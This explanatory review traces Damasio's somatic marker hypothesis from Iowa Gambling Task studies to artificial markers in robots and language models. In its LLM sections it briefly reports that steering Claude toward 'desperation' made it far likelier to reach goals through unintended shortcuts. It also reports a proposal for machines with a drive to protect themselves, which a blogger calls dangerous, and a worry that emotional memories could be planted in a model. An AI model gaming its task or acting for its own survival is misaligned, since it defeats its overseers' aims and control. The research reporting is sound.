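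The argument about sample size is stronger, but it applies less directly than Wright and Rakow suggest. Their figure of 783 people is for a correlation across people with one score each, but they had 100 or 200 choices from every player and could look for a link within each person. Two studies of 36 people are still weak evidence against a small effect, but they are better evidence against a large one, which Damasio's account seems to need because it holds that losing the signal ruins a person's life.

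### Feeling one's own heartbeat

If the body influences choices through signals that the brain senses, people who sense their bodies more accurately might make more use of them. Researchers usually test this with the heart. *StudiCare Mindfulness*, a trial of an online mindfulness course for students, describes a common method. *StudiCare Mindfulness* had people sit still and silently count their heartbeats over periods of 25, 35, 45 and 60 seconds, without taking their pulse, while a machine recorded the real number. The score for each period is:

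score = 1 − (difference between recorded and counted beats ÷ recorded beats)

Someone who counts 56 of 70 beats scores 0.8. The final score is the average over the four periods.

Wölk, Sütterlin and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced cardiac perception predicts impaired performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, compared 17 people with panic disorder to 17 people without a psychiatric diagnosis, matched for age and sex. They expected good heartbeat perception to help healthy players but harm the patients, who interpret a pounding heart as a sign of danger. As predicted, patients who perceived their heartbeats better played worse.

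This makes some sense on Damasio's account, since a person who associates a fast heartbeat with an oncoming panic attack will feel alarm that has nothing to do with the cards. But severe anxiety could also make patients both attend to their hearts and choose badly. The study had only 17 people, so a correlation had to reach about .48 to be significant. A study of this size can detect only strong correlations and tends to exaggerate the ones it finds.

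Heartbeat scores are open to doubt. A person who cannot feel their heartbeat but knows that hearts beat about 65 times a minute would score 0.93 on the counting test if their real rate were 70. Another test plays tones and asks people whether they coincide with their heartbeats. Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments*, conclude that the version with two possible answers is a poor test of how accurately people perceive their heartbeats.

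Heart rate may be more informative. Xu and Huang list a study by Crone and colleagues in which good players' hearts slowed before they chose from a bad deck, while other players' hearts did not. In another study on their list, 28 students tended to make bad choices when their hearts slowed beforehand. The slowing could be a warning, but in both studies it came before a bad card that the player went on to take.

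### Brain waves before and after a choice

Skin conductance responds with a delay, but electrodes on the scalp detect changes in the brain's electrical activity within milliseconds. Researchers average many recordings made around the same kind of event, such as a loss, and study the waves that remain. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) reviews 15 studies that used this method with the ordinary task and three that used it with a modified version.

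The most studied waves come after the player sees the result. A negative wave appears over the front and middle of the head about a quarter of a second after a bad result. Most studies find it larger after losses than after wins, though several find the opposite. In some studies, people with a larger wave chose more good cards. A later positive wave, linked to attention and memory updating, is also usually larger after losses.

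A slow negative brain wave builds up before a choice. In the standard task, it is stronger over the right front of the head before choices from bad decks. The somatic marker hypothesis predicts this sort of early signal, but in one study good and bad players showed it equally.

In the modified version, the computer highlights one deck at a time and the player decides whether to play it or pass, so the researcher knows which deck the player is considering. A bad deck produces a larger positive wave than a good one when it lights up, and the larger that wave, the more often players pass. The slow wave before the response is also larger when players pass on a bad deck than when they play it. Latibeaudiere and colleagues think this slow wave may influence the choice, which would fit the somatic marker hypothesis.

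These three studies had 26, 34 and 57 participants. They measured brain waves, which provide little evidence about the body. The waves could come from an as-if body loop, but they could equally reflect how risky the deck seems or the effort of holding back a response. The studies are mainly useful for showing that the brain responds differently to a bad deck before the player acts.

### Markers that support reasoning, and choices without markers

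Defenders of the hypothesis can accept much of this. In *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, Verweij, Senior and colleagues (2015) argue that critics who point to players' knowledge of the decks assume that markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. The Iowa group took much the same position in 2005, and it is consistent with Damasio's original account.

On this view, it no longer matters whether sweating or knowledge comes first. The remaining testable claim is that the bodily signal adds something to the choice, and the balloon and money-machine studies are more relevant to that claim. Verweij and colleagues also concede that the hypothesis is incomplete, because it does not explain why a given event produces one bodily state rather than another in a person.

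Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who has criticised the hypothesis since the 1990s, thinks that the brain does not need the bodily step. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025), he proposes that the orbitofrontal cortex learns which sights and events go with reward or punishment, and quickly relearns when the pattern changes. In his account, the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, uses these values to learn which actions get the reward. With long practice, the basal ganglia take over and the action becomes a habit. Emotions are the states that rewards and punishers produce, and a pounding heart or a damp palm is one of their effects.

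Rolls objects that bodily changes are too alike to carry the information a choice needs. Measurements of heart rate, breathing, sweat and hormones can roughly separate anger from fear, but not much more. In one experiment, people who had received adrenaline felt angry or happy depending on whether an actor insulted them or clowned around. Rolls also repeats his 1996 objection that the signal does not need to pass through the body, and adds that the brain would have to read the result back through noisy senses. He cites the patients with autonomic failure who played the card game well.

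The as-if loop avoids most of these objections, and Rolls's argument against it is weaker. He points out that the loop still requires activity in the somatosensory cortex, and he doubts that people need this area to make emotional choices about things they see. But people with damage to the right somatosensory cortex and insula play the card game badly, and Rolls himself cites evidence that greater damage there is associated with a greater loss of emotion. He suspects that the injuries also cut connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just in front. To settle this, researchers would need to study patients whose damage spares those connections.

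Rolls's account fits the pooled skin recordings well. If sweat is a noisy by-product of value, people who have learned the decks should sweat a little more before choosing the bad ones, and the relation with performance should be weak. His account can also explain the patients who could name the bad decks and still chose them, since he treats reasoning as a separate system that can pursue different goals. But a real marker measured badly would also be weakly related to performance, so the size of the correlation cannot distinguish his account from Damasio's.

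Rolls reports that in a talk in 2000 Damasio offered a weaker version, in which a marker carries no information about good or bad and merely gives the decision system a jolt. Skin conductance would suit that version better because it measures only arousal. But a player could not learn from the jolt which deck to avoid, so that knowledge would have to come from somewhere else, such as the value system Rolls describes.

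### Turning the recordings into data for a model

A choice model would need two more equations to use these signals, one for the effect of the bodily state on the choice and one for how it shows up in the recording:

total value = learned value + w × bodily state

recorded response = baseline + gain × size of bodily state + remainder from the last card + noise

The weight w sets how much the bodily state affects the choice. In the play-or-pass version, suppose a player has learned to value deck B at +0.2, considering it produces a bodily state of −0.6, and passing is worth 0. With w at 0.5, the total is −0.1, and by the softmax rule with a consistency of 2, the player plays the deck 45 percent of the time. With w at 0, the player sweats just as much but plays it 60 percent of the time.

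Comparing the two versions on the same players would work only if the bodily state is not always proportional to the learned value. If it is always three times the value, for example, the extra term multiplies the value, which has the same effect on choices as a higher consistency. No amount of data from the ordinary game could then separate the two versions. An experimenter would have to change the bodily signal independently of the money, for example with the hidden vagus nerve stimulation that Martin and colleagues gave to epilepsy patients.

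To capture the jolt version, a modeller would multiply each deck's value by the bodily state, much as ANDREA does with arousal. A larger bodily response should then make players' choices follow those values more closely, whichever deck they favour. Researchers who look only for more sweat before bad choices would miss that effect.

The recordings would have to improve as well. In the ordinary game, a player may think about several decks before picking one, and researchers attribute the whole response to the deck the player picks. Showing one deck at a time removes this problem, and a longer gap between cards would reduce the overlap with the response to the last outcome. Because sweat doesn't show whether the player expects good or bad, the modeller also needs a separate measure of this, such as the ratings in Maia and McClelland's questionnaire. The wave that follows feedback might help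 to measure prediction error, but the model would need separate terms for the size of a loss and the fact of losing, which the ordinary task confounds.

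## Artificial markers in programs, robots and language models, 1998 to 2026

In a computer program, a marker is a number or pattern that the designer put there, so the designer can switch it off and compare the results. Researchers who recorded players' sweat could not change a player's marker without also changing other things about the player. In the late 1990s, engineers began building markers into robots and software. Most wanted better machines and had no particular interest in testing Damasio's hypothesis, but their designs show which parts of his account a machine needs.

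### Emotional memories that bias a robot

Juan Velásquez, a researcher at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built one of the earliest programs with artificial markers. *When Robots Weep* (Velásquez, 1998) describes how it combined emotions, drives and behaviours. The program started with built-in reactions, which he called primary emotions. Through experience, these became attached to other things as emotional memories, which then biased what the program did next. He used the design for several simulated characters and an emotional pet robot. *An emotion-based approach to robotics* (Velásquez, 1999) describes a physical robot in which emotions did much more than produce facial expressions.

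In this design, as in Damasio's account, a basic reaction comes first and a learned link follows. But the robot's emotions are states of its control program, so its marker resembles an as-if body loop at most.

Other designers used markers to shorten the list of options. *Emotional Decision Making in System Dynamics* (Parvizian and Tarkesh, 2004) describes a 2001 proposal by Márcia Maçãs and colleagues in which emotional marks label each course of action as good or bad, and only the good ones go forward for closer study. In 2009, Mark Hoogendoorn, Robbert-Jan Merk and Jan Treur applied the hypothesis to fighter pilots in *A Decision Making Model Based on Damasio's Somatic Marker Hypothesis*. They simulated a pilot's decisions and checked the results against requirements written by experts in the field. This check can show that the simulated pilot behaves sensibly, but real pilots might reach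 the same decisions without markers.

### How a marker removes an option

A very small program can show how pruning works. It updates each option's marker with the prediction-error rule described earlier and keeps the option only while its marker is at or above a cutoff.

Suppose a program plays the Iowa decks with a learning rate of 0.1, a cutoff of 0 and every marker starting at 0. Once a deck's marker drops below the cutoff, the program never considers that deck again. The table shows what happens in the first ten cards of each deck, in the original order and in the shuffled order that Fellows and Farah used, where the penalties come early.

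| Deck | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Removed after card 5, at −1 | Removed after card 1, at −15 |
| B | Removed after card 9, at −64 | Removed after card 1, at −115 |
| C | Kept | Kept |
| D | Kept | Removed after card 2, at −16 |

With the original order, the program draws at most nine cards from deck B and then plays only good decks, which is better than most people do. With the shuffled order, it also stops drawing from deck D, a good deck, because the 250-dollar penalty came on the second card. It cannot correct this mistake because a deck's marker changes only when the program draws from that deck. Human players avoid the mistake if they occasionally try a deck that looks bad, as Maia and McClelland thought they should.

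In *Reversal Learning Based on Somatic Markers* (2013), Jens Hoefinghoff and Josef Pauli, computer scientists at the University of Duisburg-Essen, argue that a machine modelled on human decisions should also be able to drop a habitual response when it starts to go wrong. They were adding an ability that Fellows and Farah found weakened in ventromedial patients, and some critics consider that weakness the real explanation of the patients' failure on the Iowa gambling task.

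The Duisburg-Essen group also moved its marker algorithm onto Nao, a small humanoid robot. In *Implementation of a Decision Making Algorithm Based on Somatic Markers*, Hoefinghoff, Steinert and Pauli (2012) note that researchers often test emotional decision programs only in simulation, with dummy actions. A real robot acts slowly, and a program that learns from outcomes must wait for each action to finish. Learning from few examples is therefore valuable, and Damasio thought markers were good for this. In *An easily adaptable Decision Making Framework based on Somatic Markers*, the same researchers tried to make the program easier to adapt to new uses, which usually require designers to supply prior knowledge and rewrite code. Another group tried a marker in a sociable robot in *Damasio's somatic marker for social robotics* (2015), which its subtitle calls a preliminary implementation and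 test.

### Markers that raise or lower a threshold

A program can also use a marker to make an option harder or easier to choose without deleting it. In *Decision Making guided by Emotion*, Béroule and Gisquet-Verrier (2019) built a network in which two fast channels that register only rough cues guide a slow, precise channel that makes the decision. One fast channel detects emotional cues, and the other activates in advance what is likely to follow.

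The network stores each sequence of events as a chain of units. A unit fires when its own stimulus arrives together with a signal from the previous unit, and when the two add up to more than a threshold:

total input = stimulus + R × signal from the previous unit

threshold = (1 + R) × A ÷ E

A is the maximum signal strength, R is the weight of the preceding unit, and E is the unit's excitability. Emotional signals raise or lower the threshold of the units that lead to an action.

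For a unit with A at 1, R at 2 and E at 1.2, the threshold is 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5. If the stimulus and the preceding signal are both 0.9, the total input is 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.7, and the unit fires. If a bad memory lowers E to 1.05, the threshold rises to 2.86, the same input is too weak, and the network drops that action. A perfect match would still trigger the unit, because the input could reach 3. If E falls below 1, the threshold exceeds 3 and nothing can trigger the unit. The same equation therefore covers both versions of Damasio's marker, one that counts against an option and one that rules it out.

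A pleasant memory has the opposite effect. With E at 1.6 the threshold is 1.88, so a full-strength signal from the preceding unit, worth 2, fires the unit without a stimulus. This is useful in the anticipating channel, because the network can run through a familiar sequence before it happens. After a bell has come before food a few times, the bell alone activates the whole chain. In the channel that controls action, the same effect would make the network act on something that has not occurred. Béroule and Gisquet-Verrier discuss runaway emotional signals of this kind and connect them with drug craving and post-traumatic stress, in which people become oversensitive to reminders.

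They disagree with Damasio on one point, concluding that the brain has to work out a memory's emotional value when it retrieves the memory. A marker fixed when the memory formed would always steer a person away from anything that had once been unpleasant, and nobody would put up with a dull task for a later reward. Their example is a half-written scientific paper, which may attract or repel its writer depending on mood and how far ahead the writer is thinking. Damasio's example of a failing business, whose owner accepts hardship because they imagine it recovering, already relies on a similar idea.

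### Investors, grid worlds and machines with bodies

Most of these programs have no bodily signals to use. An exception is the model of investors in *Risky Choices and Emotion-Based Learning*, which starts from people's physiological arousal when they make or lose money. The model adjusts each payoff for the arousal it produced and puts the resulting "emotional values" into Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, which judges an investment by its average return and by how much the return varies. Unlike in ordinary portfolio theory, two investors who see the same returns can have different averages, because a loss that upset one may have left the other calm. The model describes how people choose assets, and a trading program would have no arousal to feed into it.

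Lima and Martinho gave markers to agents that move around a simple grid world. According to the summary in Glover (2026), *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, each marker was a single number for how good or bad something was. Such a number seems to differ only in name from the learned values in an ordinary choice model.

C. G. Johnson raised the underlying problem in the title of a paper at AISB (2004), a British convention on artificial intelligence: *Do Somatic Markers need to be Somatic?* The subtitle offers an analogy with hardware interlocks, the physical switches that stop a machine when, for example, someone opens a safety guard. An interlock doesn't pass through the software, so it works even if the software has a fault. A bodily signal might be useful for the same reason, as a check partly independent of a person's reasoning. An as-if loop would lack this advantage, since it runs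 on the same brain as the reasoning.

*Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), a blog post by SelfAwarePatterns, reports a proposal by Damasio and Kingson Man to build machines that have to keep their own internal condition within safe limits, as living things do. A machine's awareness of that condition would be its version of feeling. Man and Damasio expect this to give the machine a reason to protect itself and perhaps help it apply what it learns in one task to another. The blogger objects that a survival instinct would make such a machine dangerous, and reports their answer, which is to give it empathy as well. This design is much closer to a somatic marker than the programs above, because good and bad would depend on the machine's own condition. Winning or losing play money in the gambling task does not affect the condition of the program playing it.

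### Sloman's car horn

Many designers justified these projects by citing Damasio's patients. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, thought this justification rested on a simple logical error. He first made the argument in the late 1990s, and *Damasio's Error* (Sloman, 2009) is its most readable version. Damage to the frontal lobes harms both people's emotions and their intelligence in daily life, and Damasio's readers concluded that intelligence requires emotion. By the same reasoning, a car needs a working horn to start, because damage to the battery silences the horn and stops the car from starting. The horn and the starter fail together because both depend on the battery.

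*Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) proposes an alternative in which fast alarm systems can interrupt every layer of the mind. One layer reacts directly to events, one plans, and one monitors the other two. A creature with limited time in a changing world needs alarms because a stampede may arrive before a slow planner has finished weighing its options. Alarms must be quick, so they are rather stupid. When one disrupts another process, people may call the result an emotion. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), Sloman complains that readers had misunderstood him and a colleague since 1981. The two had argued that any machine with such alarms would be capable of emotional states, but readers took them to mean that intelligence requires emotions.

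Sloman also thinks the word "emotion" is used in two senses. If it covers every goal and preference, nobody can choose without emotion, and no experiment is needed to prove it. If it means the disruptive states that people usually have in mind, emotion often gets in the way of sensible decisions. He adds that he and many others can calmly settle a conflict between two motives by following a learned principle.

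Sloman's car-horn argument is logically valid, and it applies to more than popular summaries of Damasio. Patients with ventromedial damage lost both their anticipatory sweating and their good judgement, as would be expected if both depended on the damaged tissue, just as a car's horn and starter depend on one battery. People with pure autonomic failure are the closest human equivalent of a car with only a broken horn. They cannot produce the bodily reactions, yet they performed well on the Iowa gambling task. But Sloman objects only to inferring that emotion is needed for good judgement from the fact that brain damage impairs both. He accepts that Damasio also had a theory of how markers work, and that the conclusion might be true for other reasons.

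Three IBM researchers, Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), had already replied to Sloman's earlier papers with *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*. They argue that emotion is a component of the mind with its own functions, such as coordinating the mind's layers and acquiring new goals from experience, rather than a by-product of other processes colliding. Without it, designers must specify in advance every conflict that might arise and how to resolve it, whereas a learned emotional signal lets the machine respond to situations that nobody foresaw.

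They also cite evidence that doesn't depend on brain damage. Psychologists have changed people's moods in the laboratory and found effects on memory, perception and attention, and a good mood improves some kinds of problem-solving. This evidence avoids the car-horn objection, because the experimenter changes only the emotion. But an effect of mood on thinking doesn't show that thinking needs emotion, so Sloman could accept all these results and still say that a machine without emotions might do as well.

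Alvarado and colleagues at IBM are less convincing when they say that emotion accompanies all thought, even when nobody notices it. Sloman calls this broad definition empty. The IBM group's remark that calling a variable "anger" does not make it emotional also counts against many emotional robots. Labels aside, the group and Sloman disagree less than they seem to. Both want a fast signal that can interrupt slow reasoning. The IBM group wants it to learn from outcomes and help set goals, while Sloman's alarms are triggered by patterns and need not do either. If a machine's alarms learned which patterns had led to bad outcomes, it would have something very like Damasio's covert marker, but without the body.

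Sloman interprets the patients as having lost their preferences, and there is some anecdotal support for this. Kalidindi and colleagues mention a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had large orbitofrontal injuries and reported no longer having any preferences. But the Iowa patients did not choose at random.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The designers of these robots decided in advance what would count as an emotion. In large language models, researchers can look for something like emotion that nobody designed. Anthropic did this with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated why such models sometimes seem to react emotionally and found internal representations of emotion concepts.

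A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, one list after each of its processing layers. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers, called a vector, that corresponds to a particular concept, such as fear. The fear vector is active when the current numbers lie far along that direction. Researchers can also add some of the vector to the numbers, which they call steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

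Anthropic suggests in its summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, that models may develop this machinery because their training pushes them to act like a character with human traits. Each emotion vector becomes active when the text shows a character with that emotion. Their activity also tracked increasing danger in a user's scenario, and when a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" vector became active before Claude began its sympathetic answer. Anthropic also reports that the vectors for positive emotions were more active for things Claude preferred, and that steering with them changed its preferences. According to Glover, strengthening the "desperation" vector made Claude 14 times as likely to reach its goal through an unintended shortcut.

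The steering results are stronger evidence than the skin recordings that an emotion-like signal affects choices, because the researchers changed the signal directly. They do not show that Claude feels anything. An emotion vector is also not a somatic marker by itself, because it responds to the current text rather than the results of earlier choices, and it represents an emotion concept rather than the state of a body. *How emotions affect LLMs*, from Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, says it is debatable whether such work can teach us about biological brains, but that it is good practice in analysing a system whose every part can be inspected.

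### Stored emotion in a small model

In May 2026 Jared Glover of CapSen Robotics tried to supply the missing link to the past, with an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus helping with the design, code, analysis and writing. They studied Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with only a billion parameters that runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

To find how the model represents emotion, Glover first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. He ran eight emotional passages and eight neutral ones through the model. In layer 22, near the end of its processing, 310 of the 16,384 features were active on emotional text and almost inactive on neutral text.

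To store an experience, he recorded which features it activated and compared them with the average over all stored experiences. He kept the 50 features that differed most and combined them into one vector, because the full patterns were too alike. When he put the full patterns back into the model, it wrote the same thing whichever emotion he had recorded.

A stored vector returns when a new situation resembles the old one. The model compares the two in layer 7, an early layer that represents what a text is about. For each situation it lists the features that are more active than usual and computes:

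similarity = number of features on both lists ÷ √(length of list 1 × length of list 2)

If one list has 100 features, the other has 64, and they share 40, the similarity is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. This method picked the right memory in 19 of 20 tests. When it finds a match, the program adds the stored vector to the activity in layer 22 for every word the model writes:

new activity = old activity + α × (typical size of activity ÷ size of stored vector) × stored vector

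The added vector's size is a fraction α of the typical size, regardless of the stored vector's size. For example, if the typical size is 100, an α of 0.2 adds a vector of size 20.

The design stores a link between a kind of situation and an emotional state, and recalls that state before the model responds. This matches Damasio's mechanism better than most of the programs that simulated brain damage did, though the recalled state is a pattern learned from text.

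Glover tested the model with no memory, with facts only, with the vector only, and with both. The facts were a plain summary in the prompt, for example that the model had been robbed, bitten by a dog and hurt by a rotten floor in similar places. In one experiment the model continued a story set somewhere new, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, rated how threatening each story was without being given its condition. In the other, the model chose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been injured and delayed, and a red path, where they had arrived safely.

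| What the model received | Glover's human parallel | Threat in a story about a dark street (1 to 10) | Good choices between paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Amnesia | 3.45 | 20% |
| Vector only | None, an artificial case | 4.88 | 22% |
| Facts only | Patient with ventromedial damage | 6.60 | 52% |
| Both | Healthy person | 7.33 | 80% |

The vector alone made the stories more threatening when the setting resembled the bad memories, and slightly less threatening in a sunny marketplace that resembled the good ones. It did not improve the choices by itself, but together with the facts it raised the share of good choices from 52 to 80 percent (p < 0.01). Glover concludes that the emotional echo amplifies knowledge, and that this replicates Damasio's core finding.

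### How far the analogy holds

The path experiment is much simpler than the Iowa task because the model makes one choice, with no money, decks or series of wins and losses to learn from. Larger language models have played versions of the full game and scored well without any stored emotion.

The model also has two strong habits unrelated to memory. It tends to choose the blue path and whichever path the prompt mentions first. When the blue path came first, the model never chose well without help. It chose well 10 percent of the time with facts alone and 70 percent with facts and the vector. Since each order supplied half of the 40 responses in a condition, the totals imply that when the red path came first, the model chose well about 95 percent of the time with facts alone and 90 percent with both. The 52 percent for facts alone is thus an average of two very different results, and the vector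 helped only in the order where both habits favored the worse path. This looks more like a small model that is easily swayed by the wording of a question than like a patient who knows which deck is bad and chooses it anyway.

Even so, a signal that helps knowledge overcome a habit is interesting, and Frank and Claus gave the orbitofrontal cortex a similar role in their network. But any disturbance of the right size might have weakened the habit enough for the facts to overcome it. Glover's four conditions don't include facts with a random vector or facts with a mismatched stored emotion, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the emotion.

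The vector changed stories at a strength (α) of 0.05 but did not change choices until 0.20, a value Glover found by trying a range of strengths on the decision task. At 0.20, about half the model's responses turned into unrelated stories, and the percentages count only valid responses. If half of the attempts with both facts and vector failed in this way, only about 40 percent of all attempts ended in a good choice. The model with facts alone had no vector to disrupt its responses and might have done better overall.

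Glover's claim that the facts and the vector together add more than the sum of their separate gains also needs more data. Compared with no memory, the facts added about 32 percentage points, the vector about 2 and the combination about 60, which is about 25 points more than the separate gains combined. With 40 responses in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 27 points either way.

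With only the vector, the model chose no better than with no memory. In this respect the result contradicts the Iowa group's 1997 claim that bodily signals guide people before they know anything useful. It fits the group's later version of the hypothesis better, and would also fit the version in which a marker merely stimulates the decision system.

Glover also reports that the model could not tell two similar settings apart, such as two different warehouses, and that he failed to show statistically that a memory fades after safe visits. He worries that one terrible experience could make a machine avoid a whole class of actions, as a phobia does, or that someone could plant such memories on purpose. The small pruning program, which dropped a good deck after one early penalty, shows the simplest form of this avoidance after a single bad experience.

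### Emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, drew on the same patients in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage and could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions may act in people as something like a value function that evolution partly built in, and that today's AI systems may lack an equivalent.

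In machine learning, a value function is a learned estimate of how well things are going, measured by the reward still to come. It is most useful in long tasks, where the real result arrives late:

learning signal = reward now + value of the new situation − value of the old one

Suppose a program is looking for a fault in some software and gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds. It estimates its chances at 0.6, then tries an approach that makes things worse, and the estimate drops to 0.2. With no reward yet, the learning signal is 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the program can learn from the mistake before the whole attempt fails, as a person could from a sinking feeling about a bad plan.

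E.V.R. resembles the man Sutskever described, but patients like him still sweated after wins and losses, so they had not lost all emotion. The two failures that Colombetti separated, endless deliberation and reckless choice, also need different explanations. A missing value function explains endless deliberation quite well, because every option looks the same. Reckless choice can be explained only if the person still feels the pull of the immediate reward and has lost just the estimate of what comes later.

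The comparison also works without emotion, since simple models that keep a running value already reproduce much of the patients' play. Rolls treats the racing heart as only a side effect of such values. If he is right, the patients have a damaged value function. Their missing feelings are then another effect of the damage, like the horn in Sloman's car analogy, and don't cause their bad choices. The three patients who could name the bad decks and still chose them are hard to explain on either account, because they had a correct estimate that didn't control their choices.

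The gambling task is also a poor test of Sutskever's idea. Every card brings an immediate gain or loss, so a player only needs to learn each deck's average result. The player never has to judge whether a long piece of work is going well when it is only half done. E.V.R. faced many such judgements in his life, but his doctors knew about them only from his history. To test the comparison, researchers could give ventromedial patients a long task with no feedback until the end, plant an early sign that one approach will fail, and measure how soon they give it up.
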